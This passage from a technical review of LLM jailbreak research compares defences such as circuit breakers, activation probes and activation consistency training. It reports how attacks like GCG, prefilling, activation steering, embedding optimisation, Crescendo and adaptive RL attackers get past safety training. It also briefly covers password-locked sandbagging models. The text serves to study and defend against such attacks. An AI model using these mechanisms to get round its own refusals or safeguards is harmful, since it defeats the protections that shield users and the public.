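$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(x_s)\big)\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\big\|\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2 ,$$

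where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r .$$

For Llama-3, $\alpha$ is 10, so during training the weight on the loss that disrupts harmful activations falls from 10 to 5, while the weight on the loss that preserves everything else rises from 0 to 5. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU, and changes only small adapter matrices in layers 0 to 20.

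Suppose the original model's activation on a harmful token is (4, 3). The copy starts out identical, so the cosine similarity and the loss are both 1. If training moves the copy's activation to (5, 0), the similarity falls to 20/25 = 0.8. At (3, −4) it reaches zero, because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. Moving to (−4, −3) would make the similarity −1, but ReLU would keep the loss at zero, so the loss doesn't push the activation past a right angle.

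The loss penalises a direction without specifying a target, so the trained model doesn't always replace a harmful answer with a refusal. Under attack, it commonly starts to write something harmful and then lapses into meaningless text.

### Results against single-turn attacks

The table gives attack success rates as percentages. R2D2 is the model trained against GCG prompts. The steering attack adjusts activations along directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, which changes how readily a model refuses.

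| Attack | Mistral-7B: original / R2D2 / rerouted | Llama-3-8B: original / rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 / 16.5 / 4.9 | 12.4 / 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 / 7.8 / 11.2 | 44.5 / 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 / 59.9 / 23.3 | 18.7 / 7.5 |
| Prefilled answers | 95.0 / 46.9 / 4.9 | 84.9 / 3.3 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1 / 46.3 / 15.7 | 80.4 / 9.6 |
| Steering | 73.7 / 30.7 / 6.2 | 91.2 / 8.7 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 / 31.7 / 9.8 | 38.1 / 3.8 |

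Scores on MT-Bench hardly moved, from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3. R2D2 scored only 6.00.

R2D2 did slightly better than rerouting against GCG, the attack used to train it, and much worse against the other attacks in the table. One would expect this if harmful answers resemble each other more than the prompts that elicit them do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from Mistral's base model, whereas the rerouted model started from the instruction-tuned version.

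The steering result is perhaps the best evidence for this view. Steering switched off most of Llama-3's refusals, raising its rate of harmful answers from 12.4% to 91.2%. Under the same kind of attack, the rerouted model gave harmful answers only 8.7% of the time. Most of its protection must therefore come from something other than the refusal behaviour that steering removes.

Prefilling forges the opening line of the model's answer, which takes the model past the point at which it would normally refuse. The prefilling result is less impressive than it looks, because the training set contained harmful answers with no request in front of them, which are quite similar to a prefilled answer.

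There is also no control model given ordinary refusal training on the same harmful examples, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from rerouting and how much from the extra data.

An independent test supports the basic result but shows that the protection varies by attack. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) used the released Llama-3 model and 50 harmful requests. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which writes its own jailbreak prompts, from 82% to 6%. For an attack that uses a service's option to constrain the answer format, the rate fell only from 84% to 32%. A stronger version of the embedding attack later reached a 100% success rate on both rerouted models.

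### Rerouting and hardening a few directions

To see when the defence acts, Zou and colleagues ran a few forged opening lines through the original and rerouted models and compared the activations. In Llama-3, the two models' activations were much the same at layer 5. From layer 10, the first layer the loss targets, their cosine similarity fell sharply and the rerouted model's activations often grew much longer, although the loss does not control their length. Both changes began while the model was still processing the forged line.

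The defence reacted to harmful text that someone else had written, which is a little awkward for a claim about how models produce answers. An example on Mistral with one key word disguised fits the claim better, because the opening line did not set off the defence and the change came only after the model had started writing its answer.

Training has to do more to reroute a whole set of activations than to harden a model against the loss of one direction. ReFAT removes one component and trains the model to refuse without it. If that component accounts for a tenth of an activation's squared length, the vector left after removing it has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.95$ to the original, so the activation has barely changed by the measure that rerouting uses. The rerouting loss involves every component, and training has to reduce it on many kinds of harmful text at once.

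A model could go most of the way to satisfying the loss with a simple change, adding one long vector to every harmful activation. In the two-dimensional example, adding ten times (3, −4) to the original (4, 3) gives (34, −37). The similarity drops to about 0.10 because the added vector is much longer, but the original vector is still fully present in the sum. Zou and colleagues saw activations grow in length, as they would if the model made this change. Anyone with access to the activations could then undo the defence by removing that one direction.

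Something like this did happen with RMU, an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge. Circuit breakers grew out of RMU, which trains activations on hazardous text to match a fixed random vector. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) estimated one such direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then ablated both. The model became coherent again and recovered about 71% of its lost score on hazardous biology and 45% on cybersecurity.

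The cosine loss has no fixed target, and the defence it produces seems harder to undo in this way. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied models that answer correctly only when given a password. Resetting the activations along fixed directions recovered 99% of the hidden performance in an ordinary locked model, but none of it after they added circuit breakers. More flexible fixed transformations also failed. These models were hiding test answers rather than refusing harmful requests, so the result applies to jailbreaks only by analogy. The same edit did recover about 35% of the performance in coherent text on a circuit-broken model released by another group.

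### Reading the state without changing it

If harmful answers share an internal state, that state should also be detectable. Zou and colleagues trained two classifiers, or probes, on the activations at each token of an answer, using the same harmful and harmless examples as for rerouting. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network (MLP). If either flagged a single token, the system stopped the answer and gave a refusal instead. They set the threshold so that this system refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model did.

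| Average attack success over five conditions (%) | Undefended | Linear probe | MLP probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

The linear probe alone achieved 80% of rerouting's reduction on Llama-3 and 89% on Mistral, without changing the model. The probes' training data contained no jailbreak prompts of the kinds tested, so harmful answers obtained in different ways must share something that a simple classifier can find.

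The comparison favours the probes, as the researchers point out, because no attacker knew about them or optimised against them. The embedding attack, for example, adapts to the model it targets, so it was fitted to the rerouted model but not to the probes.

The probes may also have worked because harmful answers resemble one another as text, and a model's activations reflect the text it has just written. A probe could detect this resemblance through a signal that plays no part in producing the answer. Comparing the probes with a classifier that sees only the words of the answer, at the same false-alarm rate, would help to show how much the activations add.

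### Harmful answers or harmful topics

The rerouted model's mistakes suggest that it learned to avoid a broader state than "producing a harmful answer". Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, rose only from 2.2% to 6.2%. But *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Confirm Labs, 2024) found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic. This increase does not show up in MT-Bench scores.

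In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one participant reported that the model refused two messages that merely mentioned a bad topic: a remark about a neighbour who deals drugs, and a plea for help in getting Covid treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant replied that the model also refused harmful requests in French and a euphemistic threat, so it was "far from being just a regex" (a simple search for forbidden words).

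Both observations make sense if the model has learned to react to harmful subject matter. The training would encourage this, because Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's prompt as well as the answer. Some of the robustness may come from the model recognising harmful prompts more readily, even though the defence was meant to act only on answers.

### One state or several

Zou and colleagues also divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. On Llama-3, each model was best protected in the category it had trained on, and better protected in similar categories than in distant ones. Protection transferred better from broad categories, such as illegal activities, than from narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

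If all harmful answers shared one internal state, training on cybercrime should have protected against other harms about as well as it did against cybercrime. The result suggests that there are several related states, but there could also be a single state that examples from one narrow category don't locate well. On Mistral, the choice of training category mattered much less, so the number of states may differ between models, if the states are distinct enough to count.

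Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B and asked how many dimensions the probes' directions span. With $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ for the singular values of the matrix of directions, they defined the effective rank as

$$K=\min\Big\{m:\ \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55}\sigma_k^2}\ \ge\ 0.95\Big\}.$$

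$K$ was 1 at every layer but one, so the 55 directions were almost the same direction.

This is weaker evidence for a single state than it seems, because each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and all the probes used the same ten harmless prompts for comparison. Suppose the harmless prompts average (0, 0), one kind of harm averages (10, 1) and another averages (10, −1). The two directions from harmless to harmful then have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate, although the two kinds of harm differ in the second. The shared part might represent harmfulness, or just whatever distinguishes those ten harmless prompts from the other prompts.

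Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were highly accurate, so there was also information about harm outside the first direction. A large component common to all kinds of harm, with smaller parts specific to each, would fit both these results and the category experiment.

### The same answer after different conversations

The most direct test of the claim is to keep the harmful answer fixed and change what comes before it. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using five conversations in which Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, had succeeded against the rerouted Llama-3-8B.

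The researchers first trained probes to tell harmful from harmless answers in single-turn exchanges, and the probes were over 99% accurate on new examples. Then they ran the final answer of each Crescendo conversation through the model again. The answer's activations moved towards those of the harmful training examples when it followed a plain harmful request, but mostly overlapped with those of the harmless examples when it followed the whole conversation. Adding just one earlier turn usually made the share of tokens classed as harmful drop sharply. The original Llama-3 showed the same trend.

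The words of the answer were identical each time, so the difference must come from the context. The strong form of the claim, that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack, is therefore false for these conversations. It may still be roughly right for other attacks, such as DAN and PAIR. Chua and colleagues found that under those attacks the harmfulness direction was active again while the model wrote its answer. Circuit breakers stop most single-turn attacks, but 54.2% of Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated Crescendo attempts succeeded against them.

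A probe trained on single-turn exchanges might miss harm that the model encodes differently in a long conversation. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) avoided this problem by computing harmfulness directions from multi-turn conversations. They used three attack methods on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured activations at the end of the attacker's latest message. The activations for harmful and benign conversations became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on, which suggests that the models represent the harm as it builds up.

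The directions for the three attacks had only low to moderate cosine similarity, yet a direction computed from one attack still worked to some extent on the others. This again suggests that the internal state is partly shared. Some of the difference between the directions may reflect the style of each attack rather than harm, because each direction came from comparing attacks with harmless dialogues generated by the same method.

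## The view that jailbreaks exploit interference between features

Adding a meaningless GCG suffix to a harmful request can lower the request's activation along the refusal direction. The targeted account describes this effect but does not explain how such a suffix can produce it.

According to the interference account, a jailbreak can work even if its text has no relevant meaning. The text activates many features unrelated to harm or refusal. Each overlaps slightly with the refusal direction, and the attacker's search finds a combination whose small overlaps add up. Researchers developed this idea on tiny networks and image classifiers, so applying it to jailbreaks is still largely an extrapolation.

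### How unrelated features change a readout

In superposition, a model has more features than dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the consequence as a formula. Let $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and let $a_i$ be how active the feature is, so that the whole activation is $\mathbf{h}=\sum_i a_i\mathbf{v}_i$. The readout of feature $j$ is the projection of $\mathbf{h}$ onto its direction:

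$$\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h} \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\big(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i\big).$$

The first term is feature $j$'s own activation. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which adds its activation times its overlap with feature $j$.

Three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If feature 1 is active at 1 and the others are off, its readout is 1. Switching the other two on at 0.4 each lowers that readout to 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, although feature 1 is still active at 1.

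In a language model the overlaps are much smaller, but there are many more features. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, so even one direction per possible next token would give about 30 directions for each of its 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by only about 1/64, positive or negative.

Suppose a prompt activates 512 features unrelated to refusal, each at 0.5, and each feature's overlap with the refusal direction has size 1/64. If the overlaps have random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the readout typically moves by only $\sqrt{512}\times 0.5/64\approx 0.18$. If an attacker instead finds 512 features whose overlaps are all negative, the contributions add up, and the readout falls by 512 × 0.5/64 = 4. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average readout was 7 for harmful instructions and 2 for harmless ones,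 so a fall of 4 would take a harmful request most of the way to looking harmless.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result on the same scale. A layer needs a width of nearly $k^2$ for a single linear map to read back every combination of $k$ active features. At a width of 4,096, which is $64^2$, 64 features at full strength, all overlapping with the same sign, would shift a readout by 1.

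An attacker could also try to lower the feature's own activation $a_j$. But if the feature responds to harm in the request, this usually means asking for something less harmful, whereas an attacker who uses interference can still ask for the same thing.

A network can filter out some of this noise by learning a negative bias that sets small false readouts to zero (Gorton and Lewis, 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*). This stops inactive features from appearing active. But a jailbreak has to make an active refusal feature appear inactive, and a negative bias doesn't protect against that.

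### Experiments on toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values $\mathbf{x}$ into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$. When all the features were usually active, a network with two dimensions and five features represented the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Researchers can therefore control the amount of superposition by changing how sparse the features are.

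They then attacked the networks, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the average size of the input. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

The formula suggests why. A perturbation of fixed size moves a readout furthest when it spreads over all the features in proportion to their overlaps with the target. The readout then moves by $\sqrt{\sum_i(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i)^2}$ times the size of the perturbation, where the sum includes the target's overlap of 1 with itself. If 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, the sum is 100/20 = 5, so the squared error in that readout can be five times what it would be without superposition. In general, this error grows with the number of features per dimension.

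Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are good theories that don't involve it. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause. They trained 30 networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, used a more conventional gradient-based attack and found the same trend, except for one dip at the level of sparsity where features paired up in opposite directions. The arrangement of the features therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

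They also ran the experiment in reverse, training the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. Vulnerability fell, and so did the number of features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy setting to look for the mechanism. The inputs had 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest.

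Elimadi's settings made this outcome rather likely. By a rough calculation from those settings, the attacks ranged in size from about 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack was several times larger than any weak feature and could overwrite it. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently made networks drop more features. The experiment shows that robust training can reduce superposition by discarding weak features, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

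The interference account requires reduced superposition to cause robustness. But if the network drops weak features because an attacker can overwrite them directly, reduced superposition could instead be a by-product of robust training. Elimadi offers a second reason for dropping these features, which is that they also interfered more with the others. That is harder to assess, because a dropped feature hardly has a direction to measure.

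Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could recompute the right answer after every attack. The network receives evidence for $k$ classes, passes it through a layer with only $m$ dimensions, and has to name the class with the most evidence in total. An attack counts only if the network's answer changes and the true answer does not. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, the best small perturbation is

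$$\boldsymbol{\delta}\;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer and $\mathbf{w}_t$ and $\mathbf{w}_s$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. When classes overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for classes that have nothing to do with the switch.

A standard gradient search found perturbations with a cosine similarity to this optimum of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored about 0. But a high score was to be expected because the network is linear, and the best attack on the margin between two classes follows the same formula in any linear classifier, whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

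The experiments that removed superposition are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, each class had its own orthogonal direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the network steadily less robust. When the researchers forced one class to stay orthogonal to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

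They also tested whether an attack on one network works on another. Networks trained on uncorrelated inputs each arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When some inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the inputs were correlated, every network arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

Superposition is therefore sufficient to make a network vulnerable. It isn't shown to be necessary, and Stevinson and colleagues say so themselves.

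### Experiments on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final classification. These models process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the change in the pixels pushed towards each class, and compared this with how much each class direction overlapped with the direction from the original class to the target. They left out the original and target classes because the two measures would automatically agree on them.

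On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. For instance, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship". Strong regularisation raised the correlation without a narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79 as the activations' effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6.

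Some of this follows from the geometry. The pixel profile roughly measures how far the attack moves the narrow layer's activation along each class direction. A successful attack has to move the activation from one class towards another, and in two dimensions it can hardly do that without also moving the activation along the remaining class directions in a predictable way.

A bigger problem with reducing interference as a defence is that doing so in one layer did not make the classifiers robust. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but Shi and colleagues report that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat. The overlaps did influence which attack worked. The vulnerability may have come from interference in earlier layers or from something else.

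Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, an older image classifier, in versions that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of active features. Its reconstructions should be more accurate when the activations contain less superposition. At each level of sparsity, they were more accurate for the more robust classifiers.

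Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the autoencoder's error. One possibility is that robust training concentrates the activations in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier for the autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap less. In that case the overlaps might even grow, as they did under strong regularisation in the vision transformers.

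Shi and colleagues also consider this measure's confounds untested, and they describe a study with contrary evidence. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads across an autoencoder's units. As a network became more robust, this number could rise if the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, but it fell if the task was complex or capacity was tight. These results do not refute the toy-model mechanism, but it is unclear how much that mechanism contributes in ordinary networks.

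### Why prompts may be different

Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the change too small for a person to notice, which practically forces them to spread it thinly over many features. A jailbreak writer doesn't have this limit. If a fictional setting or a persuasive argument makes the model comply, the attacker can activate the features for fiction or persuasion as strongly as the text allows, without having to add up hundreds of tiny overlaps between features.

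Text also gives an attacker coarser control than images do. Pixels vary almost continuously, but each token activates many features at once, and the attacker cannot adjust them separately. A search like GCG could still look for a string of tokens whose features happen to interfere in the right way. Attacks that optimise the input embeddings have the fine control that interference requires, and they succeeded more often than GCG in Zou and colleagues' tests. However, an attacker with more freedom should succeed more often whether or not jailbreaks exploit interference.

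The interference account is therefore most plausible for meaningless suffixes and optimised embeddings. It is less useful for explaining role-play, persuasion and multi-turn conversations, where the meaning of the text seems to matter.

### Indirect evidence from language models

An interference attack should move activations far in directions other than the one it targets. In the worked example, the 512 features lower the refusal readout by 4, but they also move the activation by about $0.5\times\sqrt{512}\approx 11$ perpendicular to the refusal direction. The finding that suffixes transfer better when they cause a large perpendicular shift seems to support the account.

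A fuller analysis in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* weakens it. The researchers generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for. They then estimated how well a suffix's push away from refusal and its shift at right angles to the refusal direction predict success. In the table, a coefficient of 1 means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

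| Predictor of success | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Push away from refusal, joint model | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift, joint model | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

On its own, a larger sideways shift is associated with more jailbreak success on every model. After controlling for the push and for how strongly each request initially activated refusal, the association weakens on most models and changes sign on two.

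This doesn't refute the interference account. The unrelated features would lower the refusal readout, which the analysis counts as a push. A diffuse attack and a targeted one could therefore produce the same table, and both descriptions could fit the same suffix. The sideways shift is also ambiguous, because adding any string to a prompt changes the activations in many directions for reasons unrelated to refusal.

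The researchers also altered GCG to favour suffixes with a large sideways shift. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best of six settings raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000 attempts, while the strongest setting reduced it to 2. This is weak evidence, because the gain is modest, comes from the best of six settings, and is based on only 100 suffixes per setting.

The transfer results from toy models also suggest comparing the weaknesses of models trained in the same way. These weaknesses should differ if jailbreaks depend on which features happen to overlap and the overlaps vary between training runs.

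Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found such differences. They took 75 base models with a billion parameters each, pretrained on 25 data mixtures with three random seeds per mixture. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, in different random orders. They then sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models, and correlated how often each prompt got past refusal in one model with how often it did in another.

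| What two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run thus had nearly identical weaknesses, and a new run on the same data changed them almost as much as switching to different data did. Repeating a run with its original seed, which left only differences in hardware, software and the small irregularities of GPU arithmetic, still gave a correlation of just 0.844. The most effective of 91 human-written templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. (The judge wrongly counted many refusals as successes, but the difference was still there when the researchers labelled a sample by hand.)

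Interference would produce this pattern if pretraining fixes the arrangement of features and safety training adds refusal on top. But a generalisation gap would also produce it if each run learns slightly different concepts and safety training therefore covers slightly different cases. The correlation of 0.811 between separate runs is high, so most of what makes a prompt effective is not specific to one run. The prompts were also meaningful jailbreaks, for which the interference account is less plausible. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare the feature overlaps in two runs and check whether they predict which jailbreaks differ in effectiveness between the runs.

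A third line of work concerns how much interference a language model needs. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information passed through it. They penalised overlaps between the autoencoder's feature directions, then fine-tuned the rest of the model around it on mathematics problems. The penalty made the features more nearly orthogonal without reducing accuracy on a standard test of school mathematics. In one demonstration, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman instead but still got the right answer to the problem.

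At least some overlap therefore seems to be unnecessary, though the test covered only the kind of task on which they had fine-tuned the model. There is also a limit to how far anyone can reduce it. Miller and colleagues cite the Welch bound, which says that for $M$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions,

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}_j\big)^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{d}.$$

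With 65,536 feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between different features can't fall below about 0.0151. Random directions already come close, at 0.0156. A penalty on overlap can therefore separate features that lie closer together than random directions do, but it can hardly reduce overlap further unless the model represents fewer features.

### What the account predicts for defences

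The Welch bound implies that if a defence makes a model robust by reducing interference in general, the model has to give up features once the excess overlap is gone. Elhage and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their toy models. A model defended this way should therefore show less superposition or lose some ability, and probably both.

ReFAT changed MMLU scores by less than a point, and circuit breakers hardly changed MT-Bench scores. If removing interference reduces capability, as the interference account predicts, these defences must have left most of the interference in place. Alternatively, the loss could be in abilities that these benchmarks don't measure. In Elimadi's experiment the network lost its faintest features, and a language model could similarly lose subtle distinctions that broad tests rarely measure. The rerouted Llama-3 refused harmless prompts that sound toxic much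 more often, which might be a loss of this kind, although a model that reacts to harmful topics in general would make the same mistakes.

In principle, a model could protect refusal without making every feature orthogonal to every other. It could reserve one dimension for refusal and keep all other features out of it, which would take up only one dimension in 4,096. Stevinson and colleagues did something similar when they isolated a single class.

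Isolating the refusal direction would work only if interference acts on the refusal readout itself. A model has to compute refusal from earlier features, such as signs of harm in the request, and those features also overlap with others. Gorton and Lewis point out that an attacker can create false activations in one layer that become the inputs to the next, so errors build up. If suffixes work this way, isolating the refusal direction would protect only the last step.

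If this account is right, defences should also improve robustness gradually. Suppose training strengthens refusal so that an attacker has to lower the readout by 8 instead of 4. The attacker then needs 1,024 suitable features at 0.5 instead of 512. Halving the overlaps would have the same effect. Either change makes the attack harder but still possible, so success should keep rising as the attacker gets a longer suffix or more search steps. If jailbreaks instead depend on one mechanism that a defence has fully replaced, extra effort of the same kind should help the attacker much less.

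Finally, the attacks that still succeed against a defended model should activate many unrelated features weakly. To measure this, let $c_i=a_i(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i)$ be the amount that feature $i$ adds to the refusal readout because of the attack, and define the effective number of contributors as

$$N=\frac{\big(\sum_i |c_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

If 512 features each contribute −1/128, the total is −4 and $N$ is 512. If one feature contributes −3 and 64 others contribute −1/64 each, the total is also −4, but $N$ is only about 1.8. The interference account predicts a large $N$ for the surviving attacks, and the targeted account predicts a small one.

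Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features, are badly suited to this measurement because they describe each activation with a few strong features (20 in Miller and colleagues' model) and discard the rest, so they could miss hundreds of weak contributions. To work around this, researchers could split the change that a suffix causes into two parts, the few features that change most and everything left over, and add each part separately to the activations of the plain request. If the interference account is right, the leftover part should be the one that stops the model from refusing.

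## When a low attack success rate is evidence about how attacks work

Every defence described so far lowered attack success rates, and proponents of each account of jailbreaks can cite this as support. But a low rate favours one account over another only if the model really resists attacks and the rival account predicted a higher rate.

### Attacks that were too weak

In Zou and colleagues' original tests, the embedding attack, which replaces input tokens with freely adjustable vectors, succeeded against the rerouted models only 15.7% and 9.6% of the time. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that the attack had failed for technical reasons, and improved it in two stages.

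| Embedding attack on rerouted models (% success) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of its 20 answers is harmful. If every request had a 9.6% chance of being broken on each independent try, at least one of 20 tries would succeed 87% of the time, so more tries can raise the rate a lot without a better attack. The middle row is the fairer comparison with the original, and it still shows that nearly half of the apparent robustness to this attack came from the original attack's poor optimiser and starting point.

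An attacker who can adjust embeddings has far more freedom than one who writes text. In Llama-3-8B, a text attacker with 20 positions chooses 20 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while an embedding attacker with the same 20 positions sets 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers and can use the gradient to tell which way to move each one. The resulting vectors don't have to match any token, so they can put the model into states that no prompt could produce.

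Schwinn and Geisler point out that in other fields, continuous attacks without limits are expected to succeed every time. An attacker who can change a picture of a cat without limit can turn it into a picture of a dog, and no classifier should resist that. They therefore suggest using the attack as a sanity check. If a model seems to resist it, the attack is probably faulty. Their version also had a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers. Its success therefore shows that the rerouted models can still be made to give harmful answers, but it shows little about how well those models resist text attacks.

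Text attacks have since succeeded too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or other data hijack the model. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. Against circuit breakers, a text-writing attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench.

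Nasr and colleagues explain this as a failure of training on a fixed set of attacks. That explanation doesn't fit circuit breakers very well, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text rather than jailbreak prompts. But the result seriously weakens the claim that the defence works regardless of the attack.

Adaptive attacks have also succeeded against other defences that rely on activations. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) report that an adaptive attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against JBShield, a detector whose published attack success rate was 0% in some settings. They also cite Bailey and colleagues, who got past several leading activation-based defences with attacks designed to keep the activations looking normal.

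### A defence that held up better

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) had more success against an adaptive attacker. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, they applied activation consistency training (ACT) to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. ACT, which other researchers had introduced for ordinary chat models, trains a model to process a jailbreak as it would process the same request asked plainly.

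1. Pair a plain harmful request $x$ with a rewritten version $A(x)$ that jailbreaks the undefended model.
2. Run the plain request through the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and store its activations at the last few tokens that both prompts share. These are usually about six template tokens, which close the user's turn and open the model's.
3. Run the jailbreak through a copy in training, and pull its activations at those tokens towards the stored ones.
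4. Do the same with harmless prompts paired with themselves, so that the copy keeps its normal behaviour on them.

With $\mathcal{T}$ for the shared tokens, the loss on the harmful pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{l}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\big\|\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{\text{new},t}(A(x))-\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{\text{orig},t}(x)\big\|^2 .$$

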